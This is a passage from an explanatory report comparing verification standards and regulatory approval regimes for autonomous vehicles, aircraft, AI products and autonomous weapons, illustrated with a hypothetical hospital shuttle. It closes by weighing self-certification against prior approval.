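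The first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026), entered the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026. The American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) as a final draft in August. A companion specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), came out in November 2025.

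IEEE's own document for autonomous systems is P2817, a draft guide that complements IEEE 1012. IEEE describes it as helping users design a verification process that suits their system and resources. It covers how to write specifications, check components and whole systems, monitor a system while it runs, and provide evidence for certification. As a guide, it will offer advice instead of requirements. This suits a field with few settled methods, but a company's claim to have followed the guide will not prove much.

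*IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* (Arab, Ferraro and colleagues, April 2026) stated that P2817 would appear in 2026. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, June 2026) reported that P2817 was nearing completion after six years. IEEE still listed it as an active project in August. An IEEE committee had recommended extending the project's authorisation to 31 December 2026 (*NesCom recommendations*, 2025), so the project may need another extension if it isn't finished by then.

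### What remains uncovered

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, provides an outside assessment in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The committee found that guidance had progressed but that the field still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods. Its report reflects knowledge at the end of 2024, so it predates most of these newer documents.

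The committee concluded that learned components were not yet dependable enough for safety-critical systems, partly because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events. The best image classifier it cites was right 97 per cent of the time on a well-known test, while a common safety target is one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because misclassifying a photograph is not the same as causing an accident. But it supports the committee's conclusion that engineers have to make the whole system safer than its learned parts, for instance by adding other sensors, such as the shuttle's scanner.

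The National Academies committee observes that training examples serve as a learned component's specification, and that engineers need better tools for deciding what those examples must contain. Neither a safety case nor a new V&V report removes that need. In its research agenda, the committee judged that methods for proving properties of neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. Solvers have improved since then, but most of their proofs still concern small changes to single images, whereas the committee considers changes such as the weather more relevant to most applications.

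The table lists the gaps in IEEE 1012-2004 alongside the documents that address them. These include ISO 21448, the vehicle standard that sets out how to search for unknown hazards. The 2024 edition of IEEE 1012 may have narrowed some of these gaps.

| Gap in IEEE 1012-2004 | Documents that address it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Unwritten requirements:** most tasks compare documents with one another | UL 4600's prompts, ISO 21448, and P2817's advice on specifications (draft) | Proof that no important requirement is missing, and an agreed level of acceptable risk |
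| **Learned components:** trained weights have no readable design to trace | ISO/PAS 8800, SAE J3321, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (draft), and UL 4600 | An accepted way to specify training data, and proofs that cover realistic changes such as weather |
| **Open surroundings:** engineers cannot list every situation | ISO 21448, UL 4600's rule on exclusions, and the simulation guidance in ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (draft) | Reliable recognition of situations unlike the training data |
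| **Change in service:** assessment starts only when somebody proposes a change | UL 4600's indicators, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3's advice on re-evaluation (draft), and P2817's advice on monitoring (draft) | Assurance that a warning will come before the first serious accident, and lasting evidence for systems that keep learning |

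## How regulators approve autonomous vehicles, aircraft and AI products

Regulators differ widely in what they require, including whether the shuttle company has to show anyone a safety case. In the United States the company could certify its own vehicle, while in the European Union an authority would have to approve it first.

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence before use | Outside check before use | After deployment |
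|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle standards | The maker | Tests of brakes, lamps and other equipment | None, unless the maker needs an exemption | Crash reports, audits and recalls |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | A national approval authority | A safety argument, an audit and scenario tests | The authority or a designated test organisation | Reports on safety in service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The transport secretary | Evidence of safe and legal driving | Government agencies | Monitoring, fines and incident inspectors |
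| US and EU aircraft rules | The aviation authority | Compliance with design rules | The authority, which may delegate the work | Incident reports and compulsory repairs |
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider | A technical file and a quality system | Only for some products | Monitoring and incident reports |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials | Test results and a legal review | None outside the department | New tests after changes |

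### A US route for the shuttle

Under US federal law, the company itself certifies that the shuttle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and windows, but none yet sets how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA began work on such requirements in March 2026. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the requirements must be stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let makers confirm compliance. A three-year, $5 million research consortium, announced in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, will supply some of the data, so the first such standard is probably years away.

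Suppose the shuttle can reach 30 miles per hour, although its software limits it to 12 on the campus, and it keeps the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that safety drivers used in the trials. The company doesn't need federal permission; it tests the equipment and attaches a label certifying compliance. Most American robotaxis meet the existing standards this way, according to *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

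If a company removes the driving controls from a shuttle to make room for another wheelchair, the shuttle may no longer comply with standards written for human drivers. The company can then apply to NHTSA for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest.

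On 30 July 2026, the agency gave Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, the first such exemption for a commercial passenger service. Zoox had asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA expects exemption applicants to submit their safety case, along with details of the operational design domain, past testing, sensors and fallback. Because a missing steering wheel triggers this review, a federal official may read the safety case of a shuttle without a wheel but never see that of a shuttle with one, even if both run the same driving software, which poses most of the new risk.

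NHTSA used to attach one fixed list of conditions to an exemption for the vehicle's whole life, which suited driving software poorly because its abilities change with each release. The exemption now comes with an "operational authorization" that covers what the vehicle can currently do, and the agency can widen or tighten it later. For example, NHTSA might first authorize the shuttle to run on the campus loop and later allow it to serve the railway station.

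Tesla took another approach with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that the car meets every federal standard and began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day NHTSA opened an audit of that certification, which covers about 1,000 cars (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs*, 2026). WardsAuto reports that one question is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

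Zoox certified its own robotaxi in July 2022, and NHTSA began investigating in March 2023, according to Gear Live (2026). The inquiry ended in 2025, when Zoox accepted an exemption for demonstrations and agreed to withdraw its statements that the vehicle complied. A maker that certifies its own product can also decide which rules apply to the product, and an authority may take years to settle whether that decision was right.

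NHTSA has proposed changing several of the standards so that fewer driverless vehicles need exemptions. For example, a car with no human driver has little need for a wiper to clear the driver's view. But if NHTSA makes these changes before it has any standard for driving, it will lose its main reason to review a company's safety case in advance.

States fill part of this gap. In California, the shuttle company would need one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy the shuttle on public roads. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately licenses passenger services. Under rules introduced in 2018, the company has to define the operational design domain, certify that it has tested the vehicle and considers it safe there, and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. Much of this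 evidence comes from the company's own statements, but the state can withdraw the permit, as it did with Cruise. Texas required no such permit until it passed a law in 2025, and its authorisation also relies largely on the company's statements.

Once the shuttle is running, the company has to report certain crashes to NHTSA. The agency received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on these reports and others about driver-assistance systems had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. NHTSA has also told companies to stop their vehicles from interfering with police and fire crews. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

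### A European route for the shuttle

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, which fits the campus loop. A national authority decides whether to grant approval. It can leave the assessment to a technical service, which is a testing organisation it has designated.

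The company submits a description of the system, its safety concept, and its own verification and validation results. IEEE 1012 reports would be useful for the results. The company can keep confidential analyses at its offices but must let the assessors inspect them. The assessors audit the company's safety management, make spot checks to confirm that the shuttle and the development process match the documents, and test important traffic scenarios. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate with the operating manual attached.

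To be acceptable, the shuttle must not increase the risk to passengers and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. The Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours. This is stricter than the 2013 American average of about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. By the formula for accident-free tests, 100 shuttles running ten hours a day would need about 82 years without a death to show that they meet the limit, so the authority has to rely mostly on the safety argument and on tests of particular scenarios.

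Some of those scenarios have exact pass criteria. If a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path, the shuttle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than:

**t = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2**

Here v is the shuttle's speed, β is its maximum deceleration, ρ is the time the shuttle takes to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle with standing passengers, the Commission assumes that β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.12 seconds. At twelve miles per hour (5.4 metres per second), t is about 0.6 seconds, during which the shuttle would travel just under 11 feet. The rule applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before stepping out.

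The shuttle described so far would fail the rule, which requires it to miss a visitor who steps out 15 feet ahead. It takes half a second to react, then brakes at only a third of the assumed rate to protect standing passengers. It would hit the visitor at about ten miles per hour. The ten-foot rule had not exposed this because the company worked out its braking distances for people the detector sees from far away. The company would need a much harder emergency stop, and would then have to deal with passengers falling.

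The Commission also expects vehicles to meet these times in all environmental conditions, but the shuttle could not do so on wet leaves with its tyres. A company may use different figures if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. It could instead exclude leaf-covered roads from the operational design domain, but the shuttle would then have to recognise them and stop safely.

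Other requirements are less precise. After an accident, a vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it may not resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator has confirmed that it is safe. It is unclear whether this would have kept Cruise's robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian, because its software made it pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. The Commission does not ban systems from learning in service, but the company must document how such a system processes the data.

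Even after approval, member states can regulate where driverless vehicles run and how local transport services operate, so the hospital may need separate permission. The EU also allows only 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type under this scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift that limit for automated parking, but not for shuttles. After deployment, the company remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. It must record events such as collisions and emergency stops, and report safety data to the authority.

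### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. They require an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation and on real roads, and monitoring in service. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, the average human driver.

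One set, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals, so the shuttle company could avoid repeating the whole process in each one. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to turn into national law.

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives a later date for Regulation 185. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not yet in force in early December. Shuttles may need further rules even after it takes effect, because expert groups advising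 the forum concluded that they might require their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The United States voted for the template but may find it hard to adopt, because a US safety standard needs an objective test that manufacturers can use to certify their own vehicles. Japan's representative explained in March that the UN rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Competent assessors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, and a company assessing its own would have a strong incentive to accept it.

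For now, NHTSA is using guidance instead. An outline it presented in October 2026 includes possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, and verification and validation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Companies will not have to follow the guidance, but it may influence which vehicles NHTSA investigates.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it expected the full system to start in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

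Under the Act, the transport secretary authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board is in charge, as on the shuttle, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. A person in charge of a vehicle that is driving itself cannot be prosecuted for how it drives.

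An early pilot of the hospital shuttle could run under a separate permit for automated passenger services. Before granting the permit, the authority must consider how much the service will help people learn to design such services for older and disabled passengers. The case for the permit would therefore need to cover patients in wheelchairs from the start.

The Act gives the government unusually strong powers after deployment. It can demand information, fine a company, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Falsifying or withholding safety information can be a crime. That offence could matter in a case like Cruise's, where many employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators. Specialist inspectors can also investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do.

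### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities approve designs before use, but their main software guidance, DO-178C, does not suit neural networks. Developers who follow it refine requirements until a programmer could write the code from them without further information. Nobody can write requirements that detailed for a network that recognises runways.

Developers could instead treat the network as a short program that multiplies and adds, plus a large data file of weights. The program might meet every DO-178C objective. The guidance also requires data files to be correct, but in practice this means that their values match the specified ones, and a network's weights have no specification apart from the output of the training run. The network could therefore pass these checks and still mistake a motorway for a runway.

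The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach for neural networks that it calls learning assurance. Developers write requirements for the training data, check that the data cover the intended operating conditions, train the network, and test it on data not used in training. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

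EASA grades uses of AI by how much authority people keep. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works with the person as part of a team, and at level 3 it acts largely by itself. EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025, the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. A fully pilotless aircraft would need level 3, so these proposals are only a first step toward approving one.

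In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for AI instead of proposed rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze before release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses of learned AI and gain experience before approving riskier ones. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility for safety must stay with people and organisations.

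Both agencies hope to use an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, are preparing it. It adds a development process for the learned component between the existing processes for aircraft systems and for software. The first version concentrates on neural networks that engineers train on labelled data and freeze before release. The standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposals in November 2025, so neither agency could yet offer it as an accepted means of compliance.

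Regulators have approved some aircraft functions that work without a pilot. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which uses conventional software to choose an airport and land a small plane if the pilot is incapacitated. In 2023 China's aviation authority certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft that flies preset routes without a pilot on board. By the end of 2025, however, neither the FAA nor EASA had publicly approved a machine-learning component for a function whose failure could destroy an airliner.

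The FAA sometimes accepts simpler evidence when less is at stake. In 2022 it certified the Matternet M2, a small delivery drone that has carried samples between hospital buildings, after flight tests of the whole aircraft's durability and reliability. This evidence was acceptable because the drone carries no people. The same approach would face the billion-hour problem if applied to an airliner.

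### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI across many kinds of product and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The provider shows that it has met these requirements through a conformity assessment.

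The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI that sets priorities for emergency services, such as the hospital's ambulance dispatcher, as high-risk, but lets the provider assess it. The provider checks its own quality system and technical file, signs a declaration of conformity, and attaches the CE mark. The dispatcher can therefore go into use without an outside examination, although it would probably be integrity level 4 under IEEE 1012.

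Outside assessment is required mainly in two cases. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body (an assessor designated by a member state) unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. For AI in products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices, the product's existing assessment also covers the AI requirements.

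A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Like an accepted means of compliance in aviation, the standard is optional, but here the provider often judges for itself whether its alternative method is good enough.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were not ready in time, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules had been due in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the dispatcher, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital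 Omnibus on AI has been published*.

After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. A substantial change requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA similarly allows planned changes to medical devices.

These duties mostly do not apply to the shuttle. The Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own approval laws, but obliges the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. This avoids two overlapping approvals, but it means the Act will affect the pedestrian detector only when the vehicle rules change.

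### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department approves its own weapons, without certification by an outside body. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials enforce this through two reviews, one before formal development and another before the weapon enters service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

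The officials consider whether the weapon has gone through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, whether it will work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and whether its use would be lawful. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department has to test it again. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

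Reviewers this senior can stop a programme, and secrecy makes outside certification difficult. But the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and they depend on test results from lower in that organisation. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the department's independent testing office by about half, which may leave reviewers with less evidence independent of the weapon's developers. Congress has required annual reports on approvals and waivers, so some outsiders can examine the decisions afterwards.

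### The dispute over prior approval

The National Academies committee favours approval before sale. It wants governments to stop waiting for accidents before they act, and makers to show that a system is safe enough before they put it into broad use. It also notes that the FAA usually gets involved early in development and NHTSA near the end, when a basic mistake costs much more to correct.

An early review might have caught a gap in Uber's design before the crash. The design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona had not asked about this. The European Commission's example scenarios include that case, so an assessor using them would have had reason to request test results for it. Although a published list cannot cover every case, it can keep a company from overlooking obvious ones.

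Prior approval may also keep the least careful company from damaging trust in its whole industry. Uber and Cruise both lost much of the public's confidence after their accidents, and both eventually stopped developing robotaxis. Airlines have earned a great deal of trust under strict approval. At the 2022 level of risk, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before experiencing a fatal accident, according to the National Academies. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed to this record, and regulators had approved the 737 MAX before its fatal crashes.

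Medical devices offer a more direct comparison, because Europe used to approve many of them on less clinical evidence than the United States required. Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 27 per cent of new devices approved first in Europe later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. Makers may have chosen where to apply according to the kind of device, so stricter American review may not explain the whole difference. European patients also got many useful devices sooner.

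That delay is the main drawback of prior approval. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared introducing driverless cars when they are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In most of their scenarios, early introduction saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. But acting on this result requires knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer, and showing such a small improvement in the death rate takes billions of miles of driving.

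Approval rules can also lock a young technology into early designs. UN experts began work on the automated driving rules in 2019, when few people expected today's learned driving systems, and Regulation 185 will take effect in 2027 at the earliest. If it had prescribed particular sensors or software structures, it might already be out of date. The experts asked for a safety case instead, but an authority then needs staff who can judge one.

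Waymo's safety record is the best evidence for the American approach, self-certification. Its vehicles have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, and its driving software needed no federal approval, though California required permits. But the same system also allowed Uber's and Cruise's vehicles onto the road, so Waymo's record may be due more to the company than to self-certification.

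Self-certification also leaves regulators dependent on what companies tell them. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted its driver-assistance system with misleading safety statistics, and that the agency's own data had dangerous gaps. If a regulator cannot calculate each company's crash rate, it may not know which vehicles to recall.

This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because countries that approve vehicles in advance have had too few driverless ones to compare. The two sides are also arguing partly about different questions. With months of review, an assessor can judge before deployment whether a company has considered wheelchairs, falling passengers and a blinded camera, but nobody can establish a very low death rate in advance, however long the review takes.

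Regulators should therefore probably review the safety case before a vehicle carries its first passenger, then expand permission as evidence accumulates. NHTSA's new exemptions already allow this for vehicles without steering wheels, but it would make more sense to base the requirement on the driving software than on the lack of a steering wheel. An authority could let the shuttle company start with two vehicles on one campus, and decide in advance how many failures to detect a pedestrian would stop it from adding a third.
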